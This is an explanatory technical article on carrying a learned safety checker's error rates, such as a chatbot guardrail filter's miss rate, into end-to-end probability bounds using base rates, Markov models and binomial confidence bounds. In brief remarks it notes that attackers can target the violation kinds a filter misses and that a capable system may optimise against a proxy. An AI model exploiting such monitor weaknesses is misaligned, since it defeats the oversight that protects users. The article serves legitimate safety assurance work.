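# Carrying a learned checker's error rate into an end-to-end safety guarantee

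## Learned checkers and the claims that rest on them

A learned checker is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose verdict stands in for a safety requirement that nobody can write as a formula. Software companies use such models to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and carmakers use them to decide whether a pedestrian is in the road. The models make mistakes, and any guarantee for a larger system that relies on their verdicts has to account for those mistakes. To state a probability of failure for the whole system, engineers have to measure the checker's errors, put a limit on them, and carry them through a model of the rest of the system. The methods come partly from statistics and partly from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove properties of programs and machines mathematically.

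### Requirements that have no formula

Formal verification takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). A verifier answers "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it does not. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

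The specification Φ has to be exact. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) bases its specifications on linear real arithmetic, which combines linear expressions over the real numbers with connectives such as "and" and "not". According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), most tools take a condition on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. Robustness to small disturbances is easy to express in this form. For a network f, a given image x* and a small distance ε, every image x with d(x*, x) ≤ ε must get the same label as x*, so that f(x) = f(x*).

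Suppose a car must brake when a stop sign appears. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that a formula for this requirement would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign at the level of pixels. Anyone with such a formula could program the detector directly, without machine learning. People use machine learning largely because they lack such a formula, so its absence is not an oversight that a more diligent engineer could fix. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes a formal specification for perception as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

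Text is no easier to specify. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) observes that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification over strings of words, and that the small neighbourhoods which make sense for images are meaningless for text. Instead, people label example texts as harmful or acceptable, and the labelled collection becomes the working definition. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites the slogan "data is the new specification".

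A definition by examples is only as precise as the examples' labels. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists as harmful a request for advice on questioning jurors so as to exclude those with diverse viewpoints, although picking favourable jurors is ordinary work for a trial lawyer. Choi, Kim and colleagues also had three language models sort their training examples into categories of harm, and discarded 4.8% of the specialised examples because no two models chose the same category. Bensalem and colleagues add that even the best possible classifier makes some errors when people label the same input differently.

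Xie and colleagues replace the formula with a trained classifier. They train a second network g to recognise stop signs, then require that if g(x) = "yes", the driving network f must give f(x) = "decelerate". A verifier can handle this because both networks can be expressed as arithmetic constraints. On traffic-sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, their tool proved a simpler property of the same kind for every network they tried: whenever g recognises a sign of a certain class, f assigns that class too. The proof covers all possible inputs, which testing could not do. But it only relates the two networks to each other, so if g misses a stop sign, the theorem still holds even if the car doesn't slow down. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f to avoid systematic errors, which is sensible but doesn't establish how often g is wrong.

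Kezins and colleagues tried to define harm exactly, as a region that a filter could be checked against. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three filters, recorded the vector that each filter computes just before its final decision, and drew boxes around those vectors. A short calculation finds the corner of a box where the filter's score is lowest, so they could determine exactly whether the filter flags everything inside. No filter did, for any arrangement of boxes, despite good test scores. It is uncertain how much this reveals about real text, because nobody can turn a point in a box back into a prompt, and a box around scattered points also encloses empty space. The boxes also only approximate harm, so they have an error rate of their own. For the largest of the three models, a single box built from 9,900 toxic texts captured only 23% of the 100 that the researchers had held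 back.

### A filter and a taxiing aircraft

Two systems serve as examples from here on. One is a filter that reads each answer of a language model and accepts or rejects it. Choi and colleagues describe such "guardrail" models as monitors outside the language model that block or flag harmful content. The *true requirement*, the property people care about, is that no harmful answer reaches the user; a harmful answer is a *violation*. Choi and colleagues illustrate how a filter can miss a violation with the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request may be a step toward fraud, but a general-purpose filter is unlikely to know the term.

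*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines the other example, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and its angle to the line. A controller uses the two estimates to go straight or turn, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and not turn more than 35 degrees from it.

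Those limits are plain inequalities. Seshia and colleagues recommend this approach of specifying the whole system when the learned component has no formula. A minimum distance from any object, for instance, is easy to state. However, the step from pixels to position still has no formula, and TaxiNet still makes errors, which the controller acts on because it uses whatever TaxiNet returns.

The filter classifies behaviour, while TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position for another component to act on. If the filter accepts a harmful answer, the system has already failed. If TaxiNet misplaces the aircraft by a few metres, there may be no consequence, because the next picture may produce a better estimate, but several bad estimates in a row may take the aircraft off the taxiway. In both cases, an analyst needs the probability of each possible output given the true situation, and uses the same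 mathematics to derive system-level results from these probabilities.

### The four outcomes of a check

A filter can accept or reject either a violation or a harmless case. A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts how often a classifier gave each answer for each true class. The one below follows from the error counts in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a filter of this type.

| | Filter rejects | Filter accepts | Total |
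|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 391 | 6 | 397 |
| Acceptable case | 1 | 237 | 238 |
| Total | 392 | 243 | 635 |

With violations as the "positive" class, the six accepted violations are false negatives, or misses, and the one rejected harmless case is a false positive, or false alarm. Three rates follow:

- The *miss rate* is the share of violations that the filter accepts: 6 of 397, or 1.5%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it rejects: 1 of 238, or 0.4%.
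- The *residual violation rate* is the share of accepted cases that are violations: 6 of 243, or 2.5%.

The residual rate depends on how common violations are. Violations make up more than 60% of the cases in this collection, so it is unlikely to resemble a chatbot's ordinary traffic. Another filter in the same comparison missed 61 violations and rejected 85 harmless cases.

A confusion matrix can have more than two classes. TaxiNet's has three for the heading alone. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. For example, the network correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 pictures taken with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, which gives a probability of 0.675.

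Readers taking these numbers from the literature need to be careful with the word "positive". Papers on object detection use it for the object, regardless of how the object relates to safety. If the requirement is "no pedestrian in the path", the pedestrian is the violation, and the paper's *recall* (the share of real objects that the detector finds) is one minus the miss rate. If the requirement is that an object be present, such as a helmet on a building worker, the violation is the object's absence. Recall is then one minus the false-alarm rate, and the dangerous mistake, detecting a helmet on a bare head, counts as a false positive. Papers also differ in how they use other terms. Kezins and colleagues, for example, use "precision" for the share of harmless cases that their boxes correctly exclude, which most statisticians would call specificity.

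### From a table of errors to a probability for the system

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the confusion matrix to support a claim about the aircraft by building a *Markov chain*, a model with a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them at each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state. In their chain, a state holds the aircraft's true position and heading, the neural network's current estimates and the controller's action. The confusion matrix supplies the probabilities of the estimates, so the model doesn't need to include the camera or the network.

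A *Markov decision process* adds a choice at each step among several options, each with its own probabilities. For example, a chatbot's user chooses the next prompt. An analyst who does not want to guess users' habits can compute the worst case over every way of choosing.

A *temporal property* describes how a run unfolds over time, such as "the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway" or "no harmful answer gets out in the first hundred turns". Păsăreanu and colleagues write their main query as P=?[F(cte = −1)], where F stands for "eventually", cte for the distance from the centre line, and −1 for the state of being off the taxiway. *Probabilistic model checking* is the exact computation of such a probability in a finite model. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching failure from state s, and p(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. Then x(s) is 1 if s is itself a failure, 0 if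 no path leads from s to a failure, and otherwise

x(s) = Σ p(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

A program solves these equations together. In a Markov decision process, the worst-case value in each state is the largest such sum over the available options. The result is exact for the model, but some of the model's transition probabilities are estimates, calculated as ratios of counts from a finite set of pictures.

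### Data, shift and confidence

Those counts come from *test data*, labelled cases that the developers keep out of training and use to measure errors. *Calibration data* are also labelled cases kept out of training, but developers use them to set a threshold, such as the harm score above which a filter rejects. The same cases should not serve both purposes, because a threshold fitted to them tends to look better on them than on new ones. Training cases should not leak into the test data either. The table above includes 28 violations that fall outside what *COGNIT-Guard* describes as its strict clean unseen partition. Without them, the six misses are out of 369, and the miss rate rises from 1.5% to 1.6%.

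For measured errors to carry over to use, the later cases must be like the measured ones in a specific sense. Data are *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Under exchangeability, the next live case is equally likely to fall at any position among the calibration cases. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that pictures are drawn this way, from a distribution that stays fixed over time.

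That assumption fails under *distribution shift*, when the cases met in use are distributed differently from the test or calibration data. For the aircraft, the shift might come from fog or a different airport. For filters, it occurs when the conversation turns technical. On expert-labelled answers in finance, medicine and law, Choi and colleagues' specialised filter beat a leading general one by up to 15.3%. A system can also cause the shift. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car with an excellent test record whose presence gradually leads human drivers to behave more aggressively around it.

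Even without any shift, a statistical guarantee involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Bensalem and colleagues write the guarantee as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where err is the probability that the system makes an error on a new case and ε is a limit on that probability. The *confidence level*, 1 − δ, is the probability, over the draw of the test set, that the procedure yields a correct limit. A limit of 1% at 95% confidence does not mean that the system fails 5% of the time or that 95% of its answers are safe.

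Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If failures struck independently at exactly that rate, the car would still have a probability of 1/e, about 37%, of driving a million miles without one. The record therefore supports the limit at only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is about three failures per million miles.

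### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would not consider test drives sufficient. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they propose a family of methods called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. These methods have three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a proof that violations never occur or an upper bound on their probability. A learned checker's error rate could enter the second kind of certificate.

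Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests partly because tests presuppose inputs similar enough to those in deployment. Yet they also allow neural networks inside the specification. Level 4 on their scale of specifications, which runs from 0 to 7, is a logical formula whose basic terms are neural components that tie human concepts to physical states. They explain why such terms might be needed with the example of requiring that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice. This is hard to formalise because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people dispute the edge cases. If the formula contains a learned term, even a sound bound covers only violations of the learned version of the concept. The evidence that this version matches the concept is performance on examples, so the guarantee still depends on deployment inputs being similar to those examples.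 Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

The proposal remains an ambition for the most capable systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative risk bounds as a priority, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme with a similar aim. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann, wants specifications that can set, for instance, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. As machines take over the search for proofs, she expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, "exactly the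 artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully".

According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned the programme's applied work toward cybersecurity. ARIA's stated reason is the speed of AI progress, not trouble with specifications, but the change does move the work toward software, where engineers can write more of the requirements as formulas.

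## Which error rate belongs in the final claim

To calculate the probability that a violation gets past the checker, an analyst needs to know how often the system produces violations and how often the checker misses them.

### Splitting the probability of a violation

Take one fixed distribution of answers, such as the answers a chatbot gives to its ordinary users. Let V be the event that an answer is a violation, R the event that the checker rejects it, and A the event that the checker accepts it. Since the checker either rejects or accepts every answer,

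P(V) = P(V and R) + P(V and A) ≤ P(R) + P(V and A).

The inequality holds because the rejected violations are only some of the rejected answers. P(V and A), the *joint probability* that an answer is a violation and the checker accepts it, is a product:

P(V and A) = P(A | V) · P(V) = m · b.

Here m is the miss rate and b is the *base rate*, the share of violations among all the answers the system produces before filtering.

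P(R) matters when engineers use the checker only to evaluate the system, and then deploy the system without it. They might show, by proof or by testing, that the checker rarely rejects the system's answers. In that case b is the probability they want to limit, and it appears on both sides of the inequality. Solving for it gives b ≤ P(R)/(1 − m). If the checker rejects 1% of answers and misses 5% of violations, at most about 1.05% of answers are violations.

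If the checker instead works as a gate, the system replaces whatever the checker rejects. P(R) is then replaced by the probability that the checker rejects an answer and the replacement is a violation. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) divides failures this way for a learned classifier that screens control actions in a power network. An unsafe action gets through only if the classifier wrongly accepts it, or if the classifier rejects the original action and the substitute is unsafe. For a chatbot that substitutes a fixed, harmless refusal, only m · b remains. In a power network or a car, the substitute is a real action that carries risk, so its failure probability stays in the sum.

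### Misses as a share of what

The same misses produce three different numbers, depending on what they are divided by. The miss rate divides them by all violations, the joint probability by all answers, and the residual violation rate by the accepted answers. Bayes' rule gives the residual rate, with f for the false-alarm rate:

P(V | A) = m·b / (m·b + (1 − f)(1 − b)).

The denominator is the probability that the checker accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is a violation. The table applies the formula to 100,000 answers and a filter with a 5% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate.

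| | 1% of answers are violations | 20% of answers are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Accepted violations | 50 | 1,000 |
| Accepted harmless answers | 97,020 | 78,400 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Joint probability | 0.05% | 1% |
| Residual violation rate | 0.05% | 1.26% |

The checker catches 95% of violations in both columns, but its users see about twenty times as many violations in the right-hand one. The 95% catch rate therefore cannot be a guarantee about the system.

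The residual rate is the joint probability divided by the share of answers that the checker accepts. The two are close when the checker accepts nearly everything, but they can be far apart when it accepts little. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives an example in which the checker accepts thresholds for selecting safe training data rather than answers. The procedure should certify an out-of-specification threshold with a probability of at most 0.1, and the worst frequency in repeated draws of the calibration data was 0.078. On a task called Ant, the procedure certified a threshold in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. This is still within the 0.1 limit because the procedure certified so rarely. The joint probability is useful for deciding whether to run the procedure, but someone who already holds a certificate needs the residual rate. To bound that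 rate, the paper divides the limit of 0.1 by the probability of certifying. For Ant the result is above 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability but at least shows the holder that the certificate comes with no meaningful guarantee.

Published rates do not always have the denominator that their names suggest. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports a "false positive rate" of 0.63% for a small Polish-language filter on 3,000 real user prompts. The filter flagged 2.83% of the prompts, and 77.65% of the flags were correct. The 0.63% is the product of 2.83% and the remaining 22.35%, so it is a joint probability, the share of all prompts that the filter wrongly flags. It is close to the false-alarm rate here because most prompts are harmless. For misses, the difference would be large. In the left-hand column of the table, a "miss rate" computed over all answers would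 be 0.05% instead of 5%, and an analyst who multiplied it by the base rate would count the rarity of violations twice.

### Finding the base rate

Test collections are a poor guide to b, because their makers choose how many violations to include. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with NVIDIA, uses one collection in which about 7% of prompts are toxic and another in which 200 of 450 are unsafe. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) uses a Polish test collection in which 97% of the texts concern crime. A classifier that flags every text as crime scores 0.910 there on F1, a common measure of quality.

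F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are violations. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does, and the same F1 score can come from many different miss rates, so it can't be used in m · b. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives an F1 score of 82.9% for its larger model on one test set. A filter with perfect precision and a miss rate of 29% would get that score, and so would a filter with no misses and a precision of 71%.

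The cases that a filter looks for may be very rare in real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are users' messages, not harmful answers, but the same calculation applies to a filter that searches for them. With the worked example's error rates, the filter would find 47 or 48 of the 50 such messages in 100,000 and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, and adds that at such low frequencies small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

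A developer also needs b before release, when there is no traffic to measure. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proposes estimating it by having the new model write answers in existing conversations and counting the undesired ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 and five OpenAI models. Across 19 categories of undesired behaviour, whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude, 95% of the predictions came within a factor of about 11 of the rate in actual use. That is good for such rare events, but an error in b changes the joint probability by the same factor. If the estimate of b is 1% and the miss rate is 5%, an error of up to a factor of 11 either way means the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.005%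 to 0.55%. Predictions were much worse for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks.

If these estimates are used as b, the base rate will also include a learned checker's errors, because another language model judged the labels. Sheahan and Carroll also measured the deployed system with its safeguards in place. If those safeguards already include the filter in question, the measured rate is what remains after filtering, and multiplying it by m would count the filter's effect twice.

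### When the miss rate is enough

Because the base rate b cannot exceed 1, the joint probability m · b cannot exceed the miss rate m, so the miss rate can serve as a worst case when the base rate is unknown. With the example filter, at most 5% of all answers are accepted violations, even if an attacker gets the language model to produce nothing but violations. The residual rate, however, would then be 100%, because every accepted answer would be a violation, however few the filter accepts.

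*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for gates that screen AI agents' actions, for instance by checking an email for personal information before the agent sends it. The guarantee requires violations in the calibration data to be exchangeable with those the agent proposes in use, but it needs no assumption about how common violations are. Ray calls it a "marginal per-violation statement" and distinguishes it from a claim of universal safety. A gate can satisfy the guarantee by blocking everything, so reports of a low miss rate should always include the false-alarm rate.

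The worst case depends on the mix of violations, because the miss rate m is an average over easy and hard ones. Wróbel and colleagues' small filter missed 19% of violations in a test set drawn from its own data collection. It missed 44% in the crime-heavy collection that Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski also used, even though the version tested there had more training data. An attacker who can choose the kind of violation will choose one that the filter often misses, so the relevant number is the miss rate for that kind. The average also fails when developers use the checker's verdicts to select a system, because this selection favours the violations that the checker misses.

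The worst case is often too weak to be useful, even where it is valid. If a service can tolerate one harmful answer in a thousand, a 5% miss rate is not enough by itself, and the operator also needs evidence that b is at most 2%.

### What a complete claim names

An invented claim about a chatbot might read: "An answer delivered to an adult user in Britain during March has a probability of at most 0.1% of being harmful, as judged by a majority of three trained reviewers; the confidence level is 95%." Leaving out any of its six pieces of information would change the claim or make it meaningless.

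- *The event.* A harmful answer reaching a user is a different event from a filter making a mistake. The wording also has to settle the denominator: "an answer delivered" calls for the residual rate, "an answer written" for the joint probability.
- *The distribution.* Adult users in Britain in March are one population of cases. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its own tests are not representative of ordinary traffic, because it chose difficult conversations on purpose.
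- *The time span.* A probability per answer says little about a day or a year until someone supplies the number of answers. At 0.05% per answer, a service that gives a million answers a day delivers about 500 violations daily.
- *The failure probability.* This is the limit itself, 0.1% in the example. It should come from m and b together, or from m alone with a statement that it is a worst case.
- *The confidence level.* Both m and b are usually estimates from finite samples, and the stated confidence has to cover the sampling error in each.
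- *The source of the labels.* Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in conversations about mental health agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, according to OpenAI. With labels that uncertain, a miss rate of 5% describes agreement with a particular labelling procedure more than it describes harm. It also matters which cases received labels. In the test on 3,000 prompts, Wróbel and colleagues labelled only those that at least one filter had flagged, so they could not calculate a miss rate at all.

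### A network with a runtime monitor

Bensalem and colleagues propose a guarantee, P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, that looks like a complete claim. They doubt that a neural network can be free of serious errors on its own, so they run a monitor beside it. To build the monitor, developers record the features that the network computes for inputs with known labels, group similar records into clusters, and approximate the clusters with boxes. In use, the monitor accepts a decision if its features fall in a box that represents correct decisions (a positive box) and rejects it if they fall in one that represents wrong decisions (a negative box).

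The proposal uses the known points inside each box to limit the probability of error there to ε_b, with confidence 1 − δ_b. It separately limits the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs in the confirmed boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave the derivation combining the two kinds of limit to future work.

The decomposition at the start of this section suggests what it might look like. Let q be an upper limit on the probability that an input falls outside every positive box, and read ε_b as the error rate among inputs that fall inside box b. Then

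P(error) ≤ q + Σ P(b) · ε_b, summed over the positive boxes,

and the sum is no larger than the largest ε_b. Here q plays the part of P(R), and it drops out if the system has a safe response to every input outside the positive boxes. The other part is a joint probability, and each P(b) in it is one more quantity to estimate, unless the analyst settles for the largest ε_b. All the limits must also hold at once. With 100 boxes and one limit for q, a simple way to reach 95% confidence overall is to establish each limit at about 99.95%, which takes many labelled points per box. Those points must have played no part in drawing the box, or the limit will be too optimistic.

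Of the six items, the proposal is clearest about the distribution, which is the one the component meets in operation. The event is a wrong output from the component, so a claim about the whole system needs a further model. The time span is a single input, since Bensalem and colleagues relate the error to the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. The formula includes ε and δ, but the proposal doesn't assign them values. The labels come from an assumed ground-truth function, which somebody would have to supply in practice.

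Bensalem and colleagues also distinguish two ways to include the component's error in a claim about the whole system. One uses a limit on the error over all possible next inputs, and the other uses a limit for the current input. The overall limit is sufficient if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. They recommend the limit for the current input if the failures are related. For example, fog might blind a car's camera and disturb another sensor at the same time, and an average over all weather would then understate the danger of both failing together.

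### The published rates of Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 is a language model with 12 billion parameters that Meta released in 2025 to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, gives error rates for filtering answers. In English, the model misses 31% of violations (a recall of 69%) and has a false-alarm rate of 11%. Averaged over seven other languages, it misses 57% and has a false-alarm rate of 3%.

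The event is fairly well defined, since an answer is unsafe if it falls into one of 13 listed categories, from violent crime to false information about elections. The distribution is much less clear. Meta used an in-house test set and, for English, weighted each category equally. The 31% is therefore the miss rate for traffic whose violations are spread evenly across the categories, which is unlikely in practice. If a service's violations mostly fall into one category, its miss rate could be much higher or lower.

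The card doesn't give a base rate either. If its English figures, including an F1 score of 61%, came from a single pool of cases, they would imply that about 16% of the pool were violations. But the figures are averages over categories, so this is only a rough estimate for the test set, and it is no evidence of the violation rate in anyone's traffic. The card also doesn't give a time span, the number of test cases, a confidence interval, or who labelled the test set.

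An operator could still use the rates in a conditional claim. If 1% of a chatbot's English answers were violations, with the same mix of violations as in the test set, those the filter accepted would make up 0.31% of all answers and 0.35% of accepted answers. If 20% were violations, the figures would be 6.2% and 8.0%. Without a base rate, the operator could claim only that accepted violations make up at most 31% of all answers, and even this requires treating the measured miss rate as exact and the mix of violations as unchanged.

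## How much a held-out test set can show

A measured miss rate is more precise when the test contains more violations. If Llama Guard 4's 31% miss rate came from 31 misses in 100 violations, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 22% to 41%. With 3,100 misses in 10,000 violations, it would run from about 30% to 32%.

### The exact binomial bound

A safety claim needs only an upper limit. Suppose developers draw n violations independently from the population that the claim is about, and the filter's true miss rate there is m. The probability that it misses k or fewer of them is

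P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. This probability falls as m rises. The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*, u, is the value of m at which it has fallen to δ, which is 5% for a confidence level of 95%. A filter with a miss rate above u would do this well in fewer than 5% of test sets. The bound can therefore lie below the true rate only if the test set is unusually lucky, and the probability of such luck is at most 5%.

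If the filter misses nothing, the sum shrinks to (1 − m)ⁿ, so u = 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this is roughly 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, which means 2,995 violations with none missed. Every miss raises the requirement:

| Upper bound to be shown | Violations needed with no misses | With one miss | With five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
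| 5% | 59 | 93 | about 210 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 10,500 |

A checker that misses 5 of 1,000 violations has a measured miss rate of 0.5%, with an upper bound of about 1.05%. The filter in *COGNIT-Guard* missed 6 of 397, so its upper bound is about 3%.

### Where the violations come from

Only violations count toward these numbers, because a harmless answer that the filter accepts is no evidence about the filter's miss rate. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are violations, reviewers have to label about 300,000 answers to find 2,995 violations. To find as many messages that indicate suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI estimates at 0.05% of traffic, they would have to read about six million messages.

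An operator who needs only the joint probability m · b can sample ordinary answers instead, and every answer counts toward the sample size. If 2,995 randomly chosen answers include no accepted violation, m · b is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But with a base rate of 1%, a filter that misses 9% of violations would meet this limit, so the result is little evidence of how the filter performs against users who deliberately provoke violations.

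Developers often create violations for the test by hiring people to write them or having a language model generate them. The toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues used come from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection. A bound from such a collection holds for new cases from the same generator in the same proportions. For example, if a filter catches all of 2,700 insults and 300 requests for help with fraud, its miss rate is below 0.1% for that nine-to-one mixture. For fraud alone, the bound is 1% because the test has only 300 fraud cases. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo write that a realistic test of a protection system includes each class of case in proportion to its frequency in use, and they derive a bound for tests with different proportions.

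### A classifier certified by hypothesis tests

Violations are easier to find when a simulator can label them. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict whether a physical system will reach an unsafe state within a time limit. Their examples were a pendulum on a cart, a model of a neuron and a quadcopter. Unlike "harmful", "unsafe" is defined by a formula here, so a simulation can determine the right answer, and the researchers could generate as many labelled cases as they wanted. The network's advantage is its speed of about a millisecond per answer.

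Phan and colleagues certified the networks with the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each new case, the analyst compares how probable the results so far would be under two candidate error rates, and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough. To certify a rate of at most 0.2%, they compared 0.1% with 0.3% and limited the probability of either wrong verdict to 1%. About 2,300 cases without an error were enough to pass. Strictly, passing rules out only rates of 0.3% or more, since a classifier with a true rate of 0.25% has a fair chance of passing. Only 10 of their 126 tests needed more than 10,000 cases. One classifier, a majority vote of five networks, met every limit on all three systems.

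The reported "false-negative rate" divides the misses by all cases, so it is the joint probability that a case is unsafe and the checker misses it. In the pendulum's test set, 12.5% of the starting states led to an unsafe state. At that base rate, a 0.2% limit on the joint probability allows the checker to miss up to 1.6% of the unsafe cases.

The later *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree to extract specifications from labelled data. Each specification is a rule that gives the expected outputs for one region of inputs. *AutoSpec* then certifies each rule with Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent cases, with probability 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2N). With 50,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.55 percentage points. The inequality is loose when errors are rare. If none of the 50,000 cases is an error,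 it bounds the error rate at 0.55%, while the exact binomial bound is 0.006%. *AutoSpec* also measures each rule's "accuracy" over all cases, including those outside the rule's region, so a rule that applies to 0.4% of cases could be wrong every time it applies and still be 99.6% "accurate".

### Choosing and testing on the same data

The inequality also requires a rule fixed before anyone sees the data. But Jin and colleagues compute the certificates from the same cases that produced the rules, which tends to make the rules look better than they are.

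Phan and colleagues also compared thresholds on a single set of 10,000 quadcopter cases. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced the miss rate from 0.07% to zero. They were more careful when they retrained the neural network on cases it had missed, testing it on 10,000 fresh cases. After retraining, misses fell from 13 to zero, while false alarms rose from 9 to 71.

There is an exception if developers decide in advance to put the threshold at the lowest score among n violations. The bound for zero misses in n cases then remains valid, and conformal calibration is based on this. Kezins and colleagues set one of their thresholds this way, using 100 toxic texts. The resulting "perfect recall" on those texts follows from how the threshold was set, and it supports an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate for similar texts. But at this threshold, two of their filters, built on the language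 models BERT and GPT-2, rejected 59 and 83 of 100 harmless texts, respectively.

Repeated use of one test set has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a filter on the same 2,995 violations, and every version has a true miss rate of 0.1%. Each version has a 5% chance of catching them all. If the versions' misses are independent, the chance that at least one version catches them all is 64%. A developer who knows the number of versions beforehand can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which raises the requirement to about 6,000 violations with none missed. Once the developer studies the missed cases and retrains on them, the next test needs new cases. Test results also apply only to the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about vehicles, whose test results support a reliability claim only for the software they were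 running.

### Near-duplicates

The binomial formula assumes that test cases are independent. A test set with ten rewordings of each of 300 prompts has 3,000 cases, but if the filter gives the same verdict on every rewording of a prompt, only 300 cases are independent. The upper bound on the miss rate after a test with no misses is then 1% instead of 0.1%.

Partial dependence also matters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure follows another failure with probability λ. If x is the overall failure probability, the probability of n successes in a row is

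(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ = x, the formula reduces to the independent case, (1 − x)ⁿ. With x = 0.1% and λ = 90%, the probability of 2,995 successes is 74%, compared with 5% under independence, so a perfect result is only weak evidence that x is lower. Salako and Zhao applied their method to a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

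### Violations that the labellers overlook

Wrong labels are harder to detect because they change the count itself. For example, a test set might have 1,000 true violations, of which the labellers recognise 900 and mark the other 100 as harmless. A filter trained on similar labels will probably accept most of those 100 too.

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 recognised violations | 9, counted as misses | 891, counted as catches |
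| 100 overlooked violations | 80, counted as correct acceptances | 20, counted as false alarms |

The measured miss rate is 9 of 900, or 1%, with an upper bound of 1.7%. The true miss rate is 89 of 1,000, or 8.9%. The measured rate leaves out the 80 violations that both the labellers and the filter missed, and the 20 that only the filter caught are counted as false positives. A larger test set would not correct this, because it would only bring the upper bound closer to 1%.

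If the labellers overlook a share h of violations, and u is the bound for those they recognise, the most that the test supports is

m ≤ (1 − h) · u + h.

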